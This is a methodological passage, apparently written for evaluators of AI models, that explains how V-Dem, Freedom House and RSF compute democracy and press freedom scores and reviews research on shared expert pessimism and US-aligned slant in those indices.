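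Bridge coders provide more overlap by rating a second country for the same years as their own. Coppedge and colleagues give the number of bridge coders as 600 in one place and 700 in another, out of more than 5,000 experts who have worked for V-Dem.

Coppedge and colleagues admit that even this is not enough to make countries fully comparable. They therefore treat a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single year, which gives the bridge coders more weight. They also start each country's estimate from the average of its experts' raw ratings, weighted by how confident each expert reported being. Starting every country from the same middle value, the usual alternative, would pull the most and least democratic countries towards the centre.

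However, the raw average used as the starting point contains the differences in strictness that the model should remove. V-Dem lets the estimate move far from that starting point when the data support it, but some of the difference may remain where there is little overlap.

### Where V-Dem's intervals come from

For each indicator, the model produces a large set of plausible values instead of one number. The values are more spread out when the experts disagree or when only a few of them answered. V-Dem first combines related indicators into components, such as clean elections, using factor analysis. It then draws 900 values for each component at random and applies the index formula to them, which gives 900 versions of the index. The published score is the median of these versions, and the interval is the narrowest range that contains 68 percent of them.

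The interval around the final score therefore reflects the experts' disagreement, but it does not account for possible errors in the formula or the model's assumptions. If all five experts relied on the same misleading reports, they would agree, and the interval would be narrow around the wrong value.

V-Dem's dataset gives 68 percent uncertainty intervals, but the main chart in its release statement for version 16 shows 95 percent intervals. An evaluator who mixes the two will misjudge which countries' scores differ.

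### Freedom House's analysts and meetings

Freedom House settles its scores through discussion, whereas V-Dem uses a statistical model. An analyst drafts the report on a country, proposes a score for each of the 25 questions, and defends the scores at a regional review meeting with staff and outside advisers. Freedom House describes the result as a consensus, with its staff responsible for any final decision. The 2026 edition covered 208 countries and territories and involved 134 analysts and 28 advisers. *Freedom in the World Research Methodology* (2025) lists 132 analysts and around 40 advisers for the previous edition.

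When Freedom House's analysts meet to agree on scores, they can notice if one of them is scoring too strictly. If one analyst gives Ghana a 2 for conditions that earned Senegal a 3, another can object, and they can discuss the actual events. But once they agree on a 3, nobody outside the meeting can tell whether they all agreed from the start or half of them wanted a 2. V-Dem keeps its experts apart partly to preserve that information, although this means they can't challenge each other's ratings. It publishes their individual ratings without names. Freedom House publishes only the agreed scores, so an evaluator can't calculate an uncertainty interval from them.

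According to Freedom House, analysts start from a country's scores for the previous year and typically change one only if something happened during the year to justify it, such as a crackdown on the media. Changes are therefore fairly easy to interpret, because most should reflect an event. The level of a score is harder to interpret, because a country that analysts scored too generously ten years ago may still have the extra points if nothing dramatic has happened since. Freedom House doesn't revise old scores, according to its *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016).

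Freedom House can subtract up to four points from the sum of the 25 scores to account for ethnic cleansing or other forced demographic change, so the lowest possible total is −4, according to its *FAQ*.

The scores on some of the 25 questions depend on the scores on others. C1, for example, is about whether freely elected leaders determine government policy. Its score normally can't exceed the average of A1 and A2, which are about free and fair elections for the head of government and the legislature. If a country gets 1 point for each of those, it can normally get no more than 1 for C1, even if no general or oligarch interferes with the government. Rigged national elections therefore lower a country's score on at least three questions. An evaluator who wants to know only whether people can criticise the government should use the scores on free expression, not the total.

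### RSF's questionnaire and count of abuses

RSF sends a questionnaire to journalists, researchers, human rights defenders and other press freedom specialists. The 2026 version is available in 25 languages and has 124 questions and sub-questions in five categories, according to RSF's *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026). Each category gets a score from 0 to 100, and a country's total is the average of the five. Four of the category scores come entirely from the questionnaire. Two-thirds of the safety score comes from the questionnaire, and the rest comes from a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets.

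Every question has the same weight within its category, but questions in shorter categories count for more.

| Part of the score | Questions | Most that one question can add to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Political context | 35 | 0.57 points |
| Legal framework | 26 | 0.77 points |
| Economic context | 26 | 0.77 points |
| Sociocultural context | 22 | 0.91 points |
| Safety questionnaire | 15 | 0.89 points |
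| Count of abuses | none | 6.67 points in all |

To score the abuses, RSF gives each one a weight: 100 for a killing, 50 for an abduction or disappearance, 25 to 50 for an imprisonment, depending on its length, and 1 for the ransacking or closure of a newsroom. It then calculates

x = 0.15 × (sum of the weights) ÷ log₁₀(population)

abuse score = 100 ÷ (1 + x).

A country with no recorded abuses has an abuse score of 100. In a country of 10 million people, the logarithm is 7, so a single killing makes x = 0.15 × 100 ÷ 7, or about 2.14, and the abuse score falls to 32. The abuse score makes up a fifteenth of the total, so the killing lowers the total by about 4.5 points. A second killing lowers it by only 0.9 points more. After 20 killings, the abuse score is close to zero, and another 180 would lower the total by about 0.14 points. The abuse score therefore distinguishes well between countries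 with no killings and countries with one, but hardly at all between a dangerous country and one at war where journalists die every week.

The abuse score also adjusts little for population, even though a huge country can have thousands of newsrooms. One killing would still bring the score down to 37.5 if the country had a billion people instead of 10 million.

These figures cover only the direct effect of the count. The specialists who answer the questionnaire also know about the killings and will probably score the country lower because of them. In its methodology, RSF doesn't state how many specialists answer for each country or how closely they agree, so outsiders can't estimate the uncertainty.

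### RSF's change of method in 2022

RSF changed its method with the edition published on 3 May 2022, which mostly covers 2021. *RSF's Méthodologie détaillée du Classement mondial de la liberté de la presse (2022)* sets out the new definition of press freedom, the five categories and the new questionnaire. Rajpurohit notes that earlier editions had seven categories. Their scale also ran in the opposite direction, with 0 as the best score, so an evaluator who joins old and new data files without converting the old scores will make Norway appear to be one of the world's worst countries for journalists.

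Converting the scores doesn't make the two series comparable. India ranked 142nd in 2021, 150th in 2022 and 161st in 2023. The 2022 and 2023 editions used the same method, but the earlier fall from 142nd to 150th could reflect events in India, the new questions, or changes in other countries' scores.

RSF still makes comparisons across the 2022 change. RSF (2026) announced that the average score in the 2026 edition was the lowest in the index's 25-year history, and that more than half the world's countries were in its two worst categories for the first time. Press freedom may well be at its lowest in that period, but the scores are weak evidence for comparisons with years before 2022. The Wikipedia article *World Press Freedom Index* reports that RSF also changed its category boundaries in 2022.

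The questionnaire has changed less since then. It had 117 questions and sub-questions in 2022, still had 117 in *RSF's Подробная методология Всемирного индекса свободы прессы (2024)*, and had seven more by 2026. An evaluator who wants to test whether a model's information about a country is out of date, for example by comparing its answers with scores from several past years, should start no earlier than the 2022 edition and shouldn't read much into small changes between 2024 and 2026.

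### Sums and products

Freedom House adds up its item scores and RSF averages its category scores, so in both indices a strength can offset a weakness. On Freedom House's scale, a country that got no points for its elections would lose 12 points, plus 4 because of the limit on C1, but could in theory still score 84, three points more than the United States in the 2026 edition. Although the scoring method doesn't require it, real countries without fair elections also lose many points elsewhere.

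If an index multiplies parts that each run from 0 to 1, a 0 on any part makes the product 0, however good the others are. Multiplying suits a definition in which every part is essential, such as one under which a country without elections is not a democracy at all. If the parts can partly replace one another, a sum is suitable.

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression. The index is halfway between the product of the five and their weighted average. In the average, elected officials and suffrage count for an eighth each, because a government can score well on them through formal rules alone, and the other three count for a quarter each.

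Suppose, for simplicity, that a country like Switzerland before women could vote scores 0.5 on suffrage and 1 on everything else. The product is 0.5 and the weighted average is about 0.94, so the index, which is the average of the two, is 0.72. A dictatorship that holds elections for show might score 1 for elected officials and suffrage and 0.2 for the other three components. V-Dem's formula would give it 0.20, compared with 0.52 for a simple average.

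The Liberal Democracy Index combines the electoral index, E, with a liberal component, L, for individual rights and checks on the executive. Coppedge and colleagues give the formula as

0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L.

For E = 0.8 and L = 0.6, E^1.585 is about 0.702. The three terms are 0.176, 0.150 and 0.211, which add up to about 0.54. The plain mean of 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.70, and their product is 0.48.

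V-Dem's researchers chose the exponent so that a country with E = 0.5 and a perfect L would score exactly 0.5, because that is roughly where they would begin to call a country an electoral democracy. This requires 0.5 raised to the exponent to equal one-third, which makes the exponent 1.585. As a result, weak elections lower a country's score more than weak courts do, as the second row of this table shows.

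| E | L | Mean | Product | V-Dem's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The last row is close to the United States in 2025, which has 0.74 on the electoral index and 0.57 on the liberal index. Those two values imply that L is also about 0.74. (This is approximate because V-Dem applies the formula to each of the 900 draws and reports the median.) The liberal index is lower than both of its parts because of the formula, so the gap between the two indices doesn't show that American courts and civil liberties are in much worse shape than American elections. If a model rated liberal democracy in the United States at 0.74, an evaluator using the index as an answer key would record an error of 0.17, although the model's rating matches V-Dem's on both parts.

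### Critics of the formulas

In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002), Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen reviewed the leading democracy datasets of the time. They argued that an index's makers should base its aggregation rule on their theory of how the parts of democracy relate, and should publish the separate scores so that others can try a different rule. They found that Freedom House added up its items without explaining why they should count equally, and did not publish the item scores. They also criticised Polity's weights as poorly justified and pointed out that some of its items overlapped, so the same feature of a country could count twice.

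Gary Goertz argued in *Social Science Concepts* (2006) that if a definition makes contested elections a necessary condition, the index's formula must not let anything else make up for their absence. Shawn Treier and Simon Jackman applied an item response model to Polity's items in *Democracy as a Latent Variable* (2008) and found considerable measurement error, which most researchers had ignored when they used the scores in their own analyses.

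Freedom House has since addressed part of the criticism. According to its FAQ, scores for each item are now available from 2013 onwards, so anyone can reweight them. It still offers little argument for equal weights. One reason for a plain sum might be that the questions derive from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which doesn't rank rights by importance. But weighting questions equally gives more weight to subjects with more questions. The rule of law has four questions and elections have three, so the rule of law can contribute 16 points and elections only 12.

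V-Dem defends its formula on the grounds that both ways of thinking about democracy are reasonable. Coppedge and colleagues accept that voting rights matter little if elections are fraudulent, which supports multiplying. They also think Switzerland before 1971 was less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini, because Swiss people without the vote could still organise, protest and read independent newspapers. This supports adding. They saw no strong reason to prefer either method, so they gave each half the weight, which makes the equal split a compromise rather than a finding about democracy.

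V-Dem's researchers also argue that the choice of formula makes little practical difference. For the electoral index, the official formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure sum and a pure product. This is reassuring for an evaluator who uses the index as an explanatory variable across the whole world. It is less reassuring for comparisons among democracies alone, since much of the correlation comes from the distance between countries like Norway and countries like Eritrea. The correlation doesn't help an evaluator who uses the scores as an answer key, because two formulas can rank countries almost identically and still produce quite different numbers. The researchers report that the alternatives differ most in their average level.

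### What to write down

An evaluator should record the edition of the index, the year it covers, the exact variable and its interval, so that others can find the same number. "The 2025 RSF score" could mean the score in the 2025 edition, which covers 2024, or the score for 2025, which is in the 2026 edition.

| | V-Dem | Freedom House | RSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Version 16, March 2026 | *Freedom in the World 2026* | 2026 index |
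| Year covered | 2025 | January to December 2025 | 2025, plus major events before publication |
| Variable | For example, v2x_libdem | Total, subtotal or item, such as D1 | Total or category score |
| Interval | 68 percent, from the columns ending in _codelow and _codehigh | Not published | Not published |

The year given for RSF data needs a note because RSF updates a country's data if the situation there changes drastically before publication. It did so for Russia, Ukraine and Mali in the 2022 edition.

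An evaluation that uses V-Dem has to give the full variable name. In the V-Dem (2018) codebook, the electoral index is v2x_polyarchy and the liberal index is v2x_libdem. Most expert-rated indicators come in three forms. The form with no suffix is on the measurement model's own scale, typically between −5 and 5. The suffix _osp marks an estimate on the question's original scale, which can have decimals. If the model gives a country a 90 percent chance of being at level 4 and a 10 percent chance of being at level 3, the value is 3.9. The suffix _ord marks a whole level, such as 4. An evaluator who gives a chatbot one of V-Dem's questions with its original answer options should grade the reply against the _ord value.

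Keeping a copy of the data file also helps, because the next V-Dem release may change the scores for past years. According to the V-Dem release statement, the United States fell by 0.18 on the liberal index between 2024 and 2025. To reproduce that figure, an evaluator has to take both years' scores from version 16, where the 2024 score is about 0.75.

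## Checking for bias in expert judgement

V-Dem uses a measurement model to account for disagreement among experts, and Freedom House settles it in review meetings. Neither procedure helps much when the experts are all wrong in the same direction. An evaluator who uses their scores as ground truth would then treat the shared error as fact and mark down any AI model that didn't repeat it.

Political scientists have debated expert bias mostly in connection with the global decline of democracy that V-Dem and Freedom House report. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suggest that part of the reported decline may come from experts becoming more pessimistic. Their article set off an exchange in the April 2024 issue of *PS: Political Science & Politics*, and other researchers were still debating the question in 2026.

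### How experts come to share an error

Experts who keep reading that democracy is in retreat may start to expect a decline in the country they rate, and interpret ambiguous events as signs of it. A dramatic event shortly before the rating can have a similar effect, because it comes to mind easily.

Bias from shared sources is harder to notice. Five experts rating a closed country may all depend on the same few human rights reports. If the monitors who write those reports get better at finding abuses, the experts will hear of more abuses even when the true number hasn't risen. As Little and Meng recount, the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that this had happened with human rights data and had in effect made coders harsher.

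Standards can also rise, so that experts now treat something they would have overlooked twenty years ago as a serious attack on the press. Experts' opinions about governments may also affect their scores. Little and Meng point to Polity's scores for the United States, which fell from 10 to 8 after Donald Trump's election in 2016 and to 5 in 2020, the same score as Somalia and Haiti. Even the 8 was below the country's score during racial segregation in the South. The scores alone don't show whether Polity's coders applied a new standard, let their view of the president affect the score, or had been too generous about the segregation era.

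### What a measurement model can correct

An expert's rating is roughly the sum of four things:

rating = true level + the expert's own strictness + shared shift + random error.

V-Dem's model can estimate how strict an individual expert is because that expert's ratings differ consistently from colleagues' ratings, including on the vignettes. Averaging over more experts reduces random error. Little and Meng report that V-Dem experts who answer the same question typically differ with a standard deviation of 20 to 25 percent of the scale, or almost one point on a scale from 0 to 4. If the standard deviation were one point and all of it were random, the average of five experts would have a standard error of 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45 points, and the average of 100 experts would have one of 0.1 points. But if every expert also rates the country half a point too low, the average will be half a point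 too low however many experts there are.

For trends, Little and Meng's formal model of coders gives

change in score = real change + change in shared shift.

If experts have always been half a point too harsh on a country, the error doesn't affect the measured change in its score. But if they became half a point harsher last year, the country appears to decline by half a point even if nothing changed there.

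Ten V-Dem researchers, including Knutsen and Marquardt, argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that a few pessimistic experts can't pull a country's score down far, because V-Dem's model gives less weight to experts who diverge from their colleagues. They concede that the model probably couldn't adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter in the same years.

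| Error | Can the measurement model correct it? |
|---|---|
| One expert is always stricter than the others | Largely, if there is enough overlap between experts |
| One expert is erratic, or turns pessimistic alone | Largely, by giving that expert less weight |
| Some of a country's experts dislike its government | Partly, if the others don't |
| All of a country's experts rely on the same misleading reports | No |
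| All experts react to the same news, or become stricter in the same years | No |

V-Dem tries to prevent the errors in the last two rows when it collects the data. It asks narrow questions with defined answers, which should make experts' ratings less likely to reflect a general mood. Since 2020, it has also asked newly recruited experts to rate selected dates going back to 1900, so that they compare recent years with a longer history.

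### Leanings that differ between raters

A bias is easier to detect when some raters don't have it. In *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy* (2000), Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton used this principle to study ratings from 1972 to 1988. They compared ratings by Raymond Gastil, who then produced Freedom House's scores, with those of Leonard Sussman, who rated press freedom, and Arthur Banks, who compiled a large archive of country data. They used factor analysis to separate what all the ratings had in common from patterns that appeared only among a single judge's ratings. They took the common part to be democracy and the patterns specific to one judge to be that judge's error.

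The errors were related to traits of the countries. Bollen and Paxton estimated that Gastil's ratings were about 0.38 standard deviations too low for Marxist–Leninist countries and about 0.5 too high for Christian ones. Freedom House has since replaced its single rater with analysts and review meetings, so these figures don't apply to today's scores. If all three judges had been equally too harsh on Marxist–Leninist countries, the method would have missed this bias and counted it as part of those countries' measured level of democracy.

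V-Dem's own studies of its experts have found less bias. Kelly McMann and colleagues (2022) tested whether experts favour countries that match their politics when rating corruption. According to Knutsen and colleagues, experts who felt strongly about liberal democracy did not rate liberal countries as less corrupt than other experts did, and supporters of free markets did not favour free-market economies. V-Dem's researchers also found that attentive and confident experts had higher reliability estimates, while personal background made little difference. But the model estimates reliability from agreement with other experts, so an expert who shares everyone else's mistake can still score well.

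### Comparing the scores with observable facts

Experts can't reveal an error they all share, so Little and Meng turned to facts that need little judgement to record. They reasoned that leaders who undermine democracy mostly do so to stay in power, so a worldwide decline in democracy should make incumbents harder to remove. Their election and executive data start in 1980, and their data on journalists in 1992.

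| Observable fact | Trend |
|---|---|
| Incumbent party loses an election | More often until about 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Generally falling |
| Index of whether several parties can compete (0 to 1) | From about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders trying to evade term limits, 2000 to 2018 | 60 of 234 cases, of which 34 succeeded; no clear trend |
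| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng averaged twelve such variables, leaving out the two about journalists because their data start later and most countries have none in a typical year. This objective index was near its highest level in 2020, while the average V-Dem and Freedom House scores had fallen modestly over the previous decade. When they weighted countries by population, the index fell from about 2018, but the decline depended on India and China.

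Leaders might have switched to subtler methods that such facts don't capture. Little and Meng reply that subtler methods should still help incumbents win elections, and incumbents aren't winning more of them. They acknowledge that leaders may have both governed worse and cheated more, with the two effects cancelling out, but they know of no evidence for this. They also show that reports of democratic backsliding multiplied between 2000 and 2019, which could have influenced experts. More backsliding would also produce more reports, so the increase is weak evidence of expert bias on its own.

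The global decline in the expert scores is small enough that a modest bias could explain much of it. In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng calculate that if experts scored 10 of 200 countries too low by a fifth of the scale, the world average would fall by 0.2 × 10 ÷ 200, or one percent of the scale. This bias would be easy to miss in a global average, but it would be serious for an evaluator whose test includes several of those ten countries.

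### V-Dem's reply

Knutsen and colleagues first object to Little and Meng's choice of facts. Most are about elections, but elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the media and civil society instead. Several are also very lenient. For example, one measure of electoral competition gives its top score to any legislature in which the largest party holds less than 75 percent of the seats.

The objective index therefore gives strange results for single countries. China has a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because it had term limits and most of its election variables were missing. Turkey's highest score is for 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng answer that they built the index to summarise world trends and had warned against using it for single countries. But missing data can distort the world trend too. Knutsen and colleagues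 found that 43 percent of the observations lack at least a quarter of the variables, and that gaps are more common where V-Dem records a decline.

They also argue that such facts involve judgement. In the dataset behind the figures on incumbents' defeats, two coders agreed on 83 percent of cases on average, but on only 58 percent for the indicator with the least agreement.

Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs of pessimism in V-Dem's own data. Between 2012 and 2022, the Electoral Democracy Index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. If all experts had become gloomier, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Ratings of elections were the least likely to fall, and ratings of free expression, censorship and repression of civil society were among the most likely.

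They also checked whether experts had gone back and lowered their old ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed any of the relevant scores since 2019, and those experts did not become consistently harsher.

These tests make a uniform worldwide shift unlikely. They provide less evidence about a mood that affects ratings of some countries, or answers to vaguer questions, more than others. The test of revised ratings can also miss a false decline, because an expert who has grown stricter but never revisits old answers will leave generous scores for 2012 next to harsh ones for 2023. Little and Meng welcome the tests but point out that none directly examines the bias they proposed.

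Some critics suggest that alarm in the American media may influence coders, many of whom live in the United States. Gorokhovskaia, replying for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), says this description doesn't fit most of its analysts. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict each index's scores. They report a decline that starts later and is milder than some of the original indices show, and Freedom House's scores matched the facts least well. This is notable because two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply.

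The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that elections have held up fairly well, and they differ mainly over free expression and other liberties, for which observable facts are scarce. Little and Meng's own data show a rise in the number of jailed journalists, so they don't establish that press freedom is stable. Their article is also mostly about elections, so an evaluator can't cite it to dismiss a downward trend in a press freedom index.

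### Recent news and the psychology of experts

In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, Treisman offers reasons why people might overestimate the danger to democracy. People judge an event as likely if they can easily picture it, and a coup is easier to picture than a year of normal politics. They also confuse warning signs with the events themselves. For example, polarisation often precedes civil war, but most polarised countries never have one. Bad news also affects people more than good news does. Treisman presents these as hypotheses and offers no data on whether these biases affect coders.

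V-Dem records when each expert submitted a rating, so researchers can directly test whether recent news affects the scores. Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, checked whether a dramatic event just before the rating changed how experts scored earlier years, which the event couldn't have affected. It did, but only slightly, and mainly on questions directly related to the event. The result shows that experts do react to news together, but it doesn't support the idea that news strongly affects scores in general.

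### An experiment with V-Dem's experts

V-Dem's researchers tested the pessimism theory on their own experts by adding a short voluntary survey to the 2024 coding (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*). About a fifth of the eligible experts, 334 in all, completed it. Of the respondents, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about the country they knew best.

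To find out whether the first view causes the second, the researchers randomised the order of the questions. About half the experts had to think about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered about their own country first. The survey also asked about the trend in local restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with world politics. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the results were:

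| Trend in the expert's country | Country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made experts slightly more pessimistic about restaurants, but the effect on their view of local democracy was not statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can judge local democracy separately from global democracy because it is their own field. However, the intervals for the two effects overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect is smaller for democracy than for restaurants. The treatment was also weak, because nearly all the experts already believed in a global decline and changing the order of two questions could only remind them of it.

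The researchers also compared each expert's survey answers with the ratings that the expert had already given V-Dem. They measured how far each expert's ratings on the liberal democracy indicators had changed since about 2012, as a share of each indicator's scale. Going from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic view of past global trends was associated with a difference of 0.09 in that change. For views of the expert's own country, the difference was 0.16. Marquardt and colleagues call the effect of global views small, which is true for any one country because ratings vary far more for other reasons.

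It looks larger beside the average decline. The experts' mean answer on global trends was 0.18, and a neutral answer would be 0.5. If global gloom caused the whole association, a neutral group would have rated the change higher by

0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18) = 0.029.

These experts recorded an average change of −0.03, and on the least favourable reading, the association is large enough to account for nearly all of that decline. The experiment gives no sign that the association is causal. But comparing experts with one another can't detect a shift they all share, so the study only partly answers the original question.

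Forecasts provide a cleaner test of pessimism because they can later be checked against events. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, studied such forecasts with Little. Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025) reports that the experts overestimated the probability of bad events, but that their combined forecasts were remarkably accurate after an adjustment for pessimism. Democracy scores cannot be adjusted in the same way, because no later event reveals what a score should have been.

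Language models used in place of experts can also be biased. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and Garcia (2026) found that two models had consistent leanings in opposite directions.

### When the error affects an AI evaluation

How much a shared error matters depends on whether the evaluator uses a score's level or its change over time. Suppose police raid a newspaper in a country whose true press freedom score is 70 out of 100. The raid lowers the true score to 66 and makes headlines around the world. The country's experts, alarmed by the coverage, all rate the country 8 points too low. An accurate model gives the true score both before and after the raid.

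| | Before the raid | After the raid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True level | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Published index | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Accurate model | 70 | 66 | −4 |

An evaluator who treats the index as ground truth would conclude that the model is 8 points too favourable to the government and captures only a third of the decline. A model that just repeated the headlines and answered 58 would be scored as fully correct.

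An uncertainty interval wouldn't reveal the mistake. If each of five experts also has a random error of 8 points, their average has a standard error of 8 ÷ √5, or about 3.6 points. The 68 percent interval around 58 would run from about 54 to 62, which excludes the right answer. With 20 experts, the interval would be half as wide, so the accurate model would look even more clearly wrong.

Weidmann's results suggest that a single event would usually add less than 8 points. But a small shared shift can still produce a false finding if the evaluator averages over many countries. Suppose the scores of 30 countries are all shifted by 2 points. Averaging reduces the standard error to 3.6 ÷ √30, or about 0.66, but the average is still off by 2 points, so the accurate model would appear too lenient by about three standard errors.

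Real ratings can move quickly. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* reports that the experts it surveyed rated American democracy between 61 and 70 out of 100 from 2017 to 2024. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* reports that their rating then fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April. The experts had real events to react to, but the ratings don't show how much of the 14-point fall reflects those events and how much reflects alarm.

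Tests of whether models keep up with recent change are likely to include countries such as Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. All three get heavy news coverage, and the V-Dem Institute's 2026 report newly identifies a decline in each. After a crackdown, a model may look too favourable because experts scored the country too harshly or because the model's training data is outdated. An evaluator has to rule out both explanations before calling the model biased.

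A sudden shift does less harm when the evaluator only sorts countries, unless it moves a country across a cut-off, such as 60 in this example. Lasting errors about particular countries are a greater danger for sorting. Suppose experts had always disliked this government and rated it 8 points too low both before and after the raid. The index would then fall from 62 to 58, which is the correct change of −4, but both levels would be wrong.

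Errors in level are probably more common where experts know less. Weidmann and colleagues calculated how much V-Dem's experts disagreed across 54 indicators for 2023. The average standard deviation was around 0.25 points for Switzerland and Denmark and around 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya, and disagreement was generally greater for poorer and less democratic countries. High disagreement shows where the evidence leaves the most room for an expert's opinions, although it isn't the same as bias.

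An evaluator who suspects a shared error can also ask the model about facts, such as how many journalists a country jailed or whether its president left office when the term ended. Democratic Erosion (2024), a research group's policy brief, recommends event data for showing how erosion happens on the ground, and expert or objective measures for comparing countries and following trends. If a model reports such events correctly but scores the country higher than the experts do, the disagreement is about how much those events should count. If the model doesn't know about the events, its higher score is more likely to be a mistake.

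## Checking for Western and political slant

A slant is a shared error that consistently favours the same kind of country. Experts who are too pessimistic about every country lower all the scores, whereas a slant makes some governments' scores too high and others' too low. Many AI evaluations test whether a model favours the West or its rivals, and a slant in the index can make an unbiased model look biased or hide a real bias.

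People who call an index "Western" may mean any of three things.

| Complaint | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is liberal and Western | A country gains points when courts can overrule an elected majority | Another reasonable definition puts countries in a different order |
| The raters or funders favour certain states | A US ally scores higher than a US rival with the same record | Scores follow friendships even among countries with similar conditions |
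| The sources underrepresent some regions | An expert in London rates Uganda from international news reports | Raters with local sources score the same country differently |

An evaluator who wants to test for liberal democracy can use an index based on a liberal concept of democracy, and say so. Favouritism and missing sources, however, are errors under any definition of democracy.

### Does Freedom House favour US allies?

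Freedom House attracts this complaint partly because of its funding. Royce, in *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude*, calculates that the US government provided 38 percent of the organisation's funding in 1991–92 and 92 percent in 2020–21. Freedom House says that *Freedom in the World* itself takes no government money. In any case, funding only shows a possible motive. To show favouritism, a researcher has to compare Freedom House's scores with another measure of the same countries:

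Freedom House score = a + b × other index + c × closeness to the US + error.

If the two indices differ only by chance, c should be about zero. A positive c means Freedom House scores countries friendly to the US higher than the other index would predict.

Steiner (2016), in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias*, ran such tests using several other indices and several measures of ties to the United States. He found strong and consistent evidence of a substantial slant during the Cold War. The results from 1989 onward were less consistent but still suggested a slant. Most of the later data end in 2000, and Steiner warns against applying the findings to recent scores. An earlier version of the article, *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* (2011), describes the later slant as smaller but still present.

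The results may be weaker partly because ties to the United States became harder to measure. For 2000, Steiner's measure of similar alliances put Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and three other Gulf monarchies among the countries furthest from the United States, although some of them were arguably its strategic partners. The raters also changed at almost the same time as the Cold War ended. Raymond Gastil ran the survey until 1989 and produced the ratings more or less alone, with uncredited help from his wife, Jeanette. A team took over in 1990. The slant could therefore have dropped because of the end of the Cold War, the change of raters, or both.

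Bush (2017), in *The Politics of Rating Freedom*, found a similar pattern using votes in the UN General Assembly. According to Royce, her data run from 1972 to 2004, and countries that voted with the United States did better in Freedom House's ratings than in Polity's. Her main question was why so many Americans came to trust the ratings. Expertise doesn't explain the early years well, since Gastil wrote of relying on "hunches and intuitions". Bush argues that the ratings caught on because they matched their American users' ideas about what democracy is and which countries have it. Poorer countries also had to pay attention because the users included governments that give aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, uses the scores to decide which countries qualify for aid.

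Neither Steiner nor Bush estimates how large the slant is overall. Royce does, for 2,864 country-years between 1972 and 2018. He measures democracy with two Polity components, one for competition over the top office and one for competition in politics generally. His measure of the US government's attitude to a country averages its UN voting and the share of its imported weapons that came from the United States and its allies. With everything on a scale from 0 to 100, he gets

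Freedom House score = −4.8 + 0.646 × democracy + 0.399 × US attitude.

If two countries both score 60 for democracy, but one scores 25 for US attitude and the other 75, the formula predicts Freedom House scores of about 44 and 64. A 20-point gap would be very large for an evaluator, but there are good reasons to doubt that all of it is slant.

Polity mostly leaves out civil liberties, which made up half of Freedom House's rating in those years. Royce argues that his two components cover most of them anyway, and his democracy measure correlates with Freedom House's ratings at 0.881, which leaves about 22 percent of the variation (1 − 0.881²) unexplained. If countries with freer courts and newspapers also tend to vote with the United States, part of the 0.399 reflects real differences in freedom. Royce gets a similar result when he compares each country only with itself over time. That rules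 out explanations based on permanent differences between countries, but not those based on changes that happened together, since countries such as Poland became freer and moved closer to the United States in the same few years.

His choice of Polity is also open to question. He rejects V-Dem as "manifestly inaccurate", partly because it places Qatar above Russia on liberal democracy, and suspects a US bias. Rejecting it on these grounds comes close to assuming what he set out to test. Royce works at a Moscow university and published in a Russian journal, and Russia declared Freedom House an "undesirable organization" in 2024. These points don't make his regression wrong, but someone else should repeat it with other benchmarks.

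The two studies disagree about the trend. Steiner's evidence of slant weakens after the Cold War, but Royce's coefficient for US attitude rises from 41 percent of the coefficient for democracy in 1972–1991 to 84 percent in 2014–2018. The ratio could also have risen because Polity became a worse predictor of Freedom House's scores. A slant during the Cold War is well supported, but the size of the slant in today's scores is unknown.

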